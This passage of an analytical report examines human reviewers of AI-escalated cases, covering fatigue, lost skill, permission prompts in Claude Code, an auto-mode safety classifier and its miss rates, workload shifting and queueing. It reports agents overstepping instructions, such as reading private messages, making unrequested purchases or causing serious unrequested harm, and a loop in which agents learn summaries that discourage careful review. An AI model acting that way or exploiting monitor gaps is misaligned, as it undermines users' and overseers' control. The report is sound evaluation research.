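People's accuracy also varies within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly passed 82.74% of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. At those rates, reviewers of the 2,907 harmless escalated cases in the invented example would raise about 500 false alarms if they read them all in the early morning and about 820 in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in a public image-labelling dataset who had passed its attention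 checks but became at least ten points less accurate in the second half of their session.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a model in which each escalation tires the reviewer. Let *n* be the number of cases the reviewer has judged in the session. Accuracy first rises from a starting level *w*<sub>0</sub> to a peak *w*<sub>p</sub> as the reviewer warms up, then falls towards a floor *w*<sub>b</sub> according to

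accuracy = *w*<sub>b</sub> + (*w*<sub>p</sub> − *w*<sub>b</sub>) / (1 + e<sup>*k*(*n* − *m*)</sup>)

Here *m* is the number of cases at which accuracy has fallen halfway to the floor, and *k* sets how suddenly it falls. With one of their example settings and a session of 200 cases, the reviewer's accuracy starts at 80% and reaches 95% after 5 cases. It is still above 94% after 50 cases, but falls to 72.5% after 100 and close to the floor of 50% after 150. Around the hundredth case, each additional case lowers accuracy on later cases by about a percentage point.

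Escalating a case therefore makes the reviewer worse at judging the next one, an effect that the rules described earlier leave out. Zhang and colleagues' system learns to reserve the reviewer for the cases that most need one. It was more accurate than earlier methods at every level of coverage on four image datasets.

Those reviewers are simulated. In the model, fatigue depends on how many cases a reviewer has judged and not on how hard they were, breaks do not help, and a tired reviewer is as likely to err on an easy case as on a hard one. The last assumption conflicts with the evidence that people and machines struggle with the same cases.

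Mou and colleagues' reviewers are also simulated, although some reproduce how real people's accuracy changed over time. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, allowing for drift made the combined system 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than ordinary learning to defer, depending on which person's record the simulation followed. The researchers also replayed the 200 answers each of the three people had given and found similar gains, though the smallest could have been due to chance. For chest X-rays, they took the pattern of a radiologist's week from a fatigue study and exaggerated it so that differences between the methods would show.

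Neither team tried its system with working reviewers. Both studies support changing the escalation rule as people tire, but a hospital cannot use them to work out how many scans its radiologists can read before their accuracy drops. Fatigue also differs from the habit of approving permission prompts without reading them, which can develop even when the user is not tired.

### Lost practice

People who rely on AI for months may lose some of their skill. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Four centres in Poland had introduced software that points out possible growths during the examination. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

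The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous). According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before the introduction (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after it (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and an association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

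The study was not randomised, so the software may not have caused the decline. The review lists seasonal variation, other trends over time and changes in the mix of patients as other possible causes. The last is also a selection effect. If doctors used the software on higher-risk patients once they had it, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. Two three-month periods in one country are also too little to show whether the decline would continue or reverse. The review found no other direct evidence that using AI makes clinicians perform worse when they work without it.

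An escalating system would also affect practice differently. The Polish doctors had help throughout examinations, whereas a reviewer of escalated cases still judges difficult cases alone every day and loses practice mainly on easy ones. That might preserve or even improve skill on escalated cases. Reviewers could still be less prepared for an outage that returns every case to them, and a radiologist who rarely sees a normal scan may become worse at recognising one.

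### Measuring reviewers on the job

Because these effects can work in opposite directions, an evaluator has to measure reviewers' sensitivity directly, on the mix of cases that the system escalates and under normal working conditions. A good way to do this is to slip cases with known answers into the queue, as Evans and colleagues did. These cases must carry the usual message, and the system must be one that would have escalated them itself, since other cases would be too easy or too hard.

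The choice of known cases can introduce another bias. If the operator uses cases of harm that its reviewers caught in the past, it leaves out the kinds of harm they miss, and the measured sensitivity will be too high. Evans and colleagues included mammograms that radiologists had originally read as normal but that showed a visible cancer in hindsight.

Adding 10 known harmful cases a day to the invented system's 3,000 escalations would raise prevalence only from 3.1% to 3.4% and take 40 minutes of reviewers' time. Detecting a fall in sensitivity takes longer. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub> at the usual 5% significance level, the number of known harmful cases required in each period is about

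*n* = 7.84 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

Detecting a fall in the reviewer's accuracy from 90% to 79%, about as large as the one Jabbour and colleagues found among clinicians, requires about 170 cases per period, or 17 days at 10 cases a day. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% requires about 680 cases per period, or more than two months.

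The operator should record the hour of each verdict, since an average of 90% could be 95% in the morning and 85% in the afternoon. Measuring early and late hours separately, with half of the daily cases in each, takes twice as long as the figures above. The operator also needs to break down false alarms by hour, which requires adding known harmless cases or checking a sample of what reviewers flagged.

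The known cases can improve detection as well as measure it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that people missed fewer rare targets when known targets were added to a search, with feedback after each response. The benefit depended on how often the added targets were of the same kind as the missed ones. An operator that gives such feedback is measuring reviewers who have had extra training, so the result remains valid only if the feedback continues.

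To detect lost practice, the operator has to repeat the measurement every month, ideally starting before launch and including some sites that adopt the AI later. A change that appears only at the sites with the AI is unlikely to be seasonal. If the operator plans to send every case to reviewers during an outage, the reviewers also need regular tests on the ordinary mix of cases without the AI, because that is the work they would have to do.

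## How much a permission prompt catches

When a programming agent asks permission before acting, its user becomes the reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent in Claude Code's Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network. The type of action triggers the prompt, whether or not the agent is unsure, so permission prompts are weak evidence of whether an agent asks for help at the right time.

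A user may get dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, and many people find ways to avoid them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

### The automated check

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without any check. Most other actions go first to the classifier's fast filter, which makes a yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands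 but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might sway it. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

The second stage removes most false alarms but misses more dangerous actions. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the two stages could be from about 9% to 30%.

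Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. In current versions of Claude Code, it is the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic supported the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

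The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
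| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, people and the classifier caught 137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to every prompt would have raised detection by about half a percentage point. If each session had 50 prompts, people would have made 52,650 decisions to catch 6 more dangerous commands, or 8,775 for each one. In ordinary work, where dangerous commands are presumably much rarer than one per session, each extra catch would take even more decisions.

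If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 16. They caught only 6, which suggests that the commands it missed were also harder for people to recognise. Testers might have caught even fewer if they had known that an automated check had already passed the command.

The result depends far more on who has the final say.

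| Arrangement | Dangerous commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides every prompt | 143 | 13.6% |
| The classifier decides alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either can block | 943 | 89.6% |
| The classifier escalates suspicious commands and a person decides | 137 | 13.0% |

People usually mean the arrangement in the last row when they call a system safe because it escalates hard cases. If users treated escalated commands the way these testers treated ordinary prompts, they would approve most of the dangerous commands the classifier had found. Users would probably pay more attention to a rare prompt with a warning, but how much more is unclear.

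In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. For another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and escalated the other ten, including all seven that overreached, and people blocked 53.9% of the seven. Removing almost half the prompts did not make people noticeably better at judging the rest, although 18 prompts may be too few for anyone to stop reading them.

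### Getting used to prompts

In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline is probably due to *habituation*, the tendency to respond less to something the more often it recurs. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that habituation also affects how people respond to security warnings in web browsers.

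Part of the decline could be a selection effect. Someone who approves everything immediately gets through more prompts than someone who reads each one, so hasty testers may have been more common among those who reached 50 prompts.

Habituation within a session also doesn't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Shorter sessions would therefore not have raised their detection rate much above 17%. The testers may have brought a habit of approving commands from earlier work, failed to understand the commands, or seen no reason to care.

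### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March, and suggests that many do so by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, and compare two hypothetical users who each reject 300 commands.

| | Careful user | Careless user |
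|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands rejected | 10 of 10 | 0.3 of 10, on average |
| Harmless commands rejected | 290 | 299.7 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 3% |

The careful user rejects every dangerous command and 290 harmless ones that are unnecessary or take the wrong approach. The careless user rejects 3% of commands at random. A 97% approval rate would prove that users were missing dangerous commands only if more than 3% of the commands were dangerous. The rise from 93% could mean that users became less careful or that agents proposed fewer bad commands.

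OpenAI's automated reviewer for its programming agent Codex approves an even higher share, 99.1%, of real requests to act outside a restricted area of the computer (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). But the paper also reports that it denies 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent oversteps its instructions. Its approval rate alone would wrongly suggest that it hardly checks anything.

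Planted cases give an evaluator known dangerous commands without a search through real prompts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, finding 100 of them would mean examining about 100,000 real prompts and relying on the examiners' judgement of which are dangerous. Anthropic had only 52 real examples for its March test because an agent first has to attempt something dangerous and someone has to notice. A planted command supplies one dangerous case per session without risking any damage.

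However, planting dangerous commands only measures how often testers catch them. A full comparison would also need to include false alarms, but the published results from Anthropic's experiment do not report how many harmless commands the testers rejected.

### Plans and code get more attention

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. A plan describes what the agent intends to do and why, while a prompt may contain only a line of code. The 39% shows that the same users don't approve everything by reflex, but it doesn't measure how well they spot dangerous plans, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another.

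Developers' own accounts fit this contrast. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully check most or all of the code their agents write and 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who inspect the exact changes an agent makes to files were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of action without close review, perhaps because they are used to having something concrete to check.

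Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy use could otherwise have explained it, because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly.

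### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

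These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what else the safety system flags. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and the system flags all the harmful ones. If it flags 1,000 sessions in total in manual mode but 2,625 in auto mode, perhaps because blocked commands trigger flags, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes are equally safe.

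Users also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, however well users review them. The grading could favour auto mode too, since an AI grader may miss the same harms that an AI classifier misses.

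Claude runs nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, so an auto-mode session may contain more actions that could go wrong. This difference probably makes auto mode look worse in the comparison than it is. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but a randomised trial of the two modes would be much stronger evidence.

### Would other reviewers do better?

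The most serious objection to the experiment is that the testers had nothing to lose. A developer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, found that scrutiny depends partly on how important the task is and what an action could do. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who work on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of seven types of action. Both studies rely on self-reports, so neither can replace a test with planted commands in people's own projects.

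Yan's participants had nothing at risk either, yet the share of bad actions they caught was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers. The prompts they saw used plain language, the session lasted about 11 minutes, and supervising the assistant was their whole task. Bad actions were also common, at 7 in 18, so the low-prevalence effect would have been weaker. The 13.6% figure therefore seems specific to one kind of prompt and one kind of work, and better prompts might raise it considerably.

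Anthropic was also testing its own product. It commissioned outside tests of the classifier, but no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison with people. The developer Simon Willison (2026) found it easy to believe that auto mode beats constant approval requests, but asked for more independent confirmation that it protects against malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files.

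The classifier's miss rate also varies with the cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to clean up old files without saying exactly which. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions, including some that its rules exempt from checking. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it examined and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues emphasize that these stress-test results are not comparable with Anthropic's 17% figure for real traffic. They did not test people, who might have done even worse on such unclear requests.

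The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, while an agent's real mistakes often look like sensible steps taken too far. People will probably find these subtle errors even harder to catch. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who completed programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. When they missed a defect, they were often still highly confident.

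### Where people should still review

Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. In March, it called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" for such work. In its documentation, it also suggests Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. This advice is compatible with the experiment if the reviewer is unusually attentive. Such a reviewer may also have information that is unavailable to the classifier, such as which database customers are using.

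But switching to Manual mode also turns off the classifier. On commands like those in the experiment, a user would have to catch more than 89% to gain from the switch. An organisation can find out whether its engineers catch that many only by planting such commands as a test.

Users can also stay in auto mode and keep prompts rare by writing a rule that forces a prompt only for particular actions, such as deploying software to customers. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues count 720 actions in 10,000 that would have required a person's approval under the manual system. With the automated reviewer, the agent stopped three times to ask a person.

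## How to measure the work shifted onto people

An AI system that keeps 70% of cases can save people less than 70% of their work if the cases it escalates take longer to review. In the invented example, a person would need 1 minute for each of the 7,000 cases the AI keeps and 4 minutes for each of the 3,000 it escalates. Reviewing every case would take 19,000 minutes a day, while reviewing only the escalated ones takes 12,000. The AI therefore removes 70% of the cases but only 37% of the review time, and the average case a reviewer sees takes 4 minutes instead of 1.9.

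Time spent is only one part of the burden. A change that reduces one part can increase another or move the burden to someone else, so an evaluator needs to measure each part separately.

| Part of the burden | How to measure it | Who may bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Escalations per person per day | Reviewer, user |
| Minutes | Average time per case, including follow-up work and travel | Reviewer, patient, another clinic |
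| Difficulty | Disagreement between reviewers on the same cases | Reviewer |
| Interruption | Interruptions per hour and time taken to resume the earlier task | User |
| Distress | Repeated questionnaires, sick leave, resignations | Reviewer, patient |
| Blame | Who faces consequences for an error, compared with who could have prevented it | Reviewer, user |

Difficulty needs to be measured separately from review time because a hard case does not always take long. A reviewer who cannot tell what a blurred scan shows may guess quickly.

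The time people lose to interruptions is easy to overlook. Suppose a programmer gets 50 permission prompts a day and spends 10 seconds reading each one, or about 8 minutes in total. If returning to the earlier task takes another minute each time, the prompts take up about 58 minutes a day, but a log of review times would include only the 8 minutes spent reading.

### Fewer cases and less time

Let *c* be coverage and *r* the average time a person needs for an escalated case divided by the average time for a kept one. The share of reading time saved is then

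time saved = *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*)

If *r* is 1, the share of time saved equals coverage. In the invented example, *r* is 4, so the share is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 4), or 37%.

Real ratios can be much lower. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in German breast screening spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations the AI tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* timed 11 radiologists on 18,680 chest X-rays. When they could not see the AI's results, they averaged 13.1 seconds on images in which it had found nothing and 18.4 seconds on the others. The overall average was 14.8 seconds, which implies that the AI had found nothing in about 68% of the images.

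| | Cases removed | Time ratio *r* | Reading time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70% | 4.0 | 37% |
| German mammograms | 57% | 1.7 | 43% |
| Chest X-rays | 68% | 1.4 | 60% |

The radiologists in both studies read every image, so the last column shows a calculation of the time they would save by skipping the normal ones. It assumes they would read the others at the same speed, although a higher share of abnormal images might slow them down. The German times come only from radiologists who were using the AI. In the chest X-ray study, seeing the AI's results cut the reading time for images it found normal to 10.8 seconds and barely changed the time for the others. If the same happened in Germany, 43% understates the saving compared with having no AI.

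### The Norwegian estimate

Reading time is only part of a radiologist's job. In Norway's breast-screening programme, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated the effect of replacing one of them with AI. A person would still look at every image, so the AI would handle no cases alone.

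Hovda and colleagues collected the number of radiologist positions at all 16 breast centres and took the number of examinations and the reading times from the screening database. The median reading took 25 seconds and the mean was 41, excluding readings of more than ten minutes, during which the radiologist had probably been interrupted or forgotten to log out. The mean is the right figure for staffing because total time depends on the long readings too. The researchers rounded the mean up to a full minute to avoid underestimating the work.

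At two minutes per examination, the 247,122 examinations in 2024 took about 8,240 hours. That is 6.5 years of full-time work, at 7 hours a day and 180 days a year. The centres have 70.7 radiologist positions, so reading mammograms takes about 9% of the radiologists' time. Replacing one reader would halve the number of readings but reduce the radiologists' total workload by only about 4.5%.

Extra recalls, in which women return for further tests, could easily cancel this saving. Radiologists already spend an estimated 6.2 years of work on recalls. Each takes about an hour, and the AI saves one minute per examination, so one extra recall for every 60 examinations would cancel the saving. That would mean a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9%, or to only 4.3% if a reading takes the measured 41 seconds. Hovda and colleagues calculate that a rate of 5.5% would add 4.6 years of work,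 compared with the 3.3 saved. They note that trials so far suggest no change in recalls or a modest increase. If AI cut the rate to 2.0%, it would save a further 2.3 years. Radiologists would also have more work if they had more disagreements to settle in meetings.

These figures are estimates, and no centre measured a saving. Some positions were vacant, so reading probably makes up more than 9% of the work radiologists do, although rounding up the reading time inflates that figure. The estimate also leaves out the work of installing, testing and monitoring the AI, some of which the same radiologists would do.

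### Google's eye screening in Thailand

The Norwegian calculation counts only radiologists' time. In Thailand, an early trial of Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease moved work onto nurses and patients. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Before the software, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the images to an ophthalmologist, often several weeks' worth at once. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that the results typically came back one to two weeks later. The software could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

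Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics to observe and interview the nurses. The software was trained on high-quality images and rejected any below a quality threshold. But the nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

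Under the original rules, patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some had trouble getting time off work or had no car. Nurses lost time retaking or editing images, and were frustrated when the software rejected photographs in which they could see no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added delays. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

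A test of the model's accuracy would not measure these burdens. Rejecting unclear images might even improve the model's score, because it tends to lower the error rate on the rest. If 20 of every 100 patients had to travel and each lost half a day, they would lose ten days in total, which reviewers' timesheets would not include.

The researchers then changed the rules so that eye specialists would review a rejected image alongside the patient's medical records and decide whether a visit was necessary. Beede (2020) reports in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that this added to the specialists' workload but reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety.

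Some of the original referrals were worthwhile. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites evidence that half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease. It also found that human graders called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable, and warns that needlessly high rates could strain the eye clinics that receive the referrals. The difference between those two rates could mean 240 extra appointments per 1,000 patients, paid for by an institution that had no say in setting the threshold.

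*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* tested the accuracy of the software in Thailand's screening programme on 7,651 patients, 31.5% of whom got a referral for eye disease, poor vision or an ungradable image. An evaluator would need to count the ungradable images separately to measure the work shifted onto people. Specialists also checked every image as a safety measure, so the software could not reduce their reading during the trial.

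### Angry customers and disturbing posts

In customer service, an AI system can make a case harder before a person receives it. The customer may already be annoyed after spending ten minutes failing to get help. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that people who took over from an AI agent did substantially worse when the customer was already upset, partly because the workers became less engaged after taking over. An evaluator could send a random sample of similar requests straight to people to separate the harm done by the failed conversation from the difficulty of the original request.

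In a survey of South Korean call-centre workers described by Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, 63.1% had dealt with customers' complaints about AI systems at their workplace. But some of the strain on such workers has other causes. *Making call center jobs better*, a report on a survey of 2,100 American call-centre workers, cites research linking stress and burnout to electronic monitoring, rigid schedules and pressure to perform. An employer that introduces AI may change these at the same time.

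The best data on distress come from content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025), Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. They measured distress over the previous week with the CORE-10 questionnaire and used another scale for trauma caused by exposure to other people's suffering. About 24% of those surveyed had moderate to severe distress.

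Moderators who daily saw content they found distressing scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 8.7 points higher on the trauma scale. Those who saw it weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who saw it less often. If exposure causes the distress, the harm may come mainly from daily exposure, and a system that moves people from weekly to daily exposure could do them a lot of harm.

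The survey cannot establish that, because people answered it only once. Moderators who were already distressed may have found more of the content distressing. The sample also did not include the company's former moderators, some of whom may have left because of the work.

An escalating system can reduce the total number of harmful cases people see and still increase the number each person sees. In the invented example, reviewers who read everything would see 100 harmful cases in 317 hours, or one every 3 hours and 10 minutes. With the AI, they see 93 in 200 hours, or one every 2 hours and 9 minutes. If the employer cuts staff in proportion to the hours, each remaining reviewer sees 47% more harmful cases a day. If it keeps everyone and gives them other work in the freed hours, each sees 7% fewer.

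### Blame for the system's errors

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the last person in an automated process often takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled a stall they should have been able to correct. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. The rules for certifying autopilots encouraged this focus, because they count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot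 a specified time to take over. Under those rules, when the handover goes wrong, the failure can only be the pilot's.

Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise her, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was off because Uber's system was driving. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, might face charges.

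The operators in these cases made mistakes, or may have. Elish doesn't dispute that, but argues that they received more blame than their share of control justified. A few famous accidents can't show how often this happens, and Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation.

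Elish concludes that operators are most exposed to blame just after a well-publicised accident, and when they knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. Reviewers of escalated cases are often in that second position, because the escalation is a warning. In the invented example with 90% reviewers, people miss 9.3 harmful cases a day and the AI misses 7. An organisation that follows up only escalated cases will learn of the 9.3, each recorded under a reviewer's name, but not the AI's 7. Reviewers will seem responsible for all the misses, although they account for 57% of them.

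To measure blame, an evaluator could sample errors and ask outside assessors how much time, information and authority each person involved had. The assessors should answer before they learn whom the organisation disciplined or named. If reviewers regularly face consequences for errors that the assessors think the reviewers could not have prevented, the system has shifted blame onto them.

### Proposals to protect reviewers

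Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that vendors and regulators tell users to check an AI agent's work, but hardly anyone gives them the means to do it well. Users have to judge a rapid stream of plans, commands and explanations while pursuing their own task, and long use of automation can erode the skills they need for this.

A feedback loop is also possible. A tired user approves fluent summaries without reading them closely, and the developer records the approvals as successes and trains the agent on them. The agent then learns to write more confident summaries that are easier to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

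Their position paper groups its proposals under six headings.

| Heading | Example | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's | More minutes per case |
| Decision design | The agent completes a unit of work and presents it all at once | Later discovery of errors |
| Behavioural monitoring | Software tracks whether reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same | Surveillance of workers |
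| Training and exercises | People regularly do the task without AI | Hours of slower work |
| Workload and scheduling | Employers enforce breaks and rotate people between tasks | More staff |
| Role design | Nobody reviews output that they would benefit from approving | A separate reviewer |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the surveillance problem and the risk that people will satisfy a measure without doing better work. A reviewer whose employer checks review times can leave each case open for longer. The other drawbacks in the table are inferences, but they matter because most of the proposals would use up some of the time that the AI saved. In the invented example, a ten-minute break every hour would raise the staff time for escalated cases from 200 hours a day to 240. Adding a second review of one escalated case in ten would raise it to 264. If people reading the ordinary mix of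 cases did not need these measures, the saving would fall from 37% to 17%.

Role design is also impractical for a programmer who works alone, since the person approving the agent's actions is the one who wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend an automated check as a supplement, but for this programmer it may be the only second review available.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on a lot of research about automation but do not test their proposals on people who supervise agents. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan as an agent carries it out. This is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't prove that they won't adapt. Testing the same reviewers repeatedly over a year or two could settle the question.

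### Do workers gain from losing routine cases?

Employers can reply that routine work is also a burden, and that many people are glad to lose it. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved, even though the new job involved hate speech and images of abuse. Nurses in Thailand hoped to use the software to improve their own assessments and to convince doctors who dismissed their judgement. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

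Some of this evidence concerns AI that takes over clerical work rather than easy calls. AP News' *AI shakes up the call center industry* (2025) describes an agent in Athens who no longer has to write notes or search through menus during calls. *Customer Service Representative’s Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), based on interviews with 13 staff at a Chinese power company's call centre, likewise found that AI can relieve them of typing and memorising. A worker could welcome this help, which makes every call easier, and still dislike having AI take the easy calls, which leaves a day of hard ones.

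An employer could measure how the mix of cases affects reviewers by randomly assigning them to three groups for several months. One group would get the ordinary mix, another only escalated cases, and the third escalated cases with some routine ones mixed in. Hours, pay, targets and monitoring would have to be the same for all three. Every month, the employer would measure distress, sick leave, accuracy on planted cases and how many people wanted to stay in their group. It would also need to follow up with anyone who resigned, since a group can look healthier once its unhappiest members have left.

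CORE-10 scores in Spence and DeMarco's survey had a standard deviation of 7.2 points. With that spread, the trial would need about 40 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.5 points, which is the gap between people exposed daily and those exposed weekly or monthly. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 160 people per group. That is more than most clinics employ, but a large platform or call centre could easily recruit that many.

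## What happens when more cases arrive than people can handle

Even when reviewers have enough time for an average day's cases, some cases can wait for hours. Cases arrive irregularly, and a reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock cannot save that time for a rush at eleven. The wait depends mainly on how close the workload is to the most that reviewers can handle.

### Queues with one reviewer

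The *arrival rate*, λ, is the average number of cases that arrive in an hour. The *service rate*, μ, is the number that a reviewer can finish in an hour of steady work. *Utilisation*, ρ, is λ/μ, the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait before the reviewer starts on a case is

wait = ρ / (μ − λ)

Suppose a reviewer can finish 10 cases an hour. If 8 arrive per hour, utilisation is 0.8 and the average wait is 0.8/(10 − 8) = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes.

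| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | One case in 20 waits longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 53 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 114 minutes | 5 hours 53 minutes |

Increasing arrivals from 8 to 9.5 adds 19% to the work and makes the average wait almost five times as long. At 10 or more arrivals, the average wait keeps growing.

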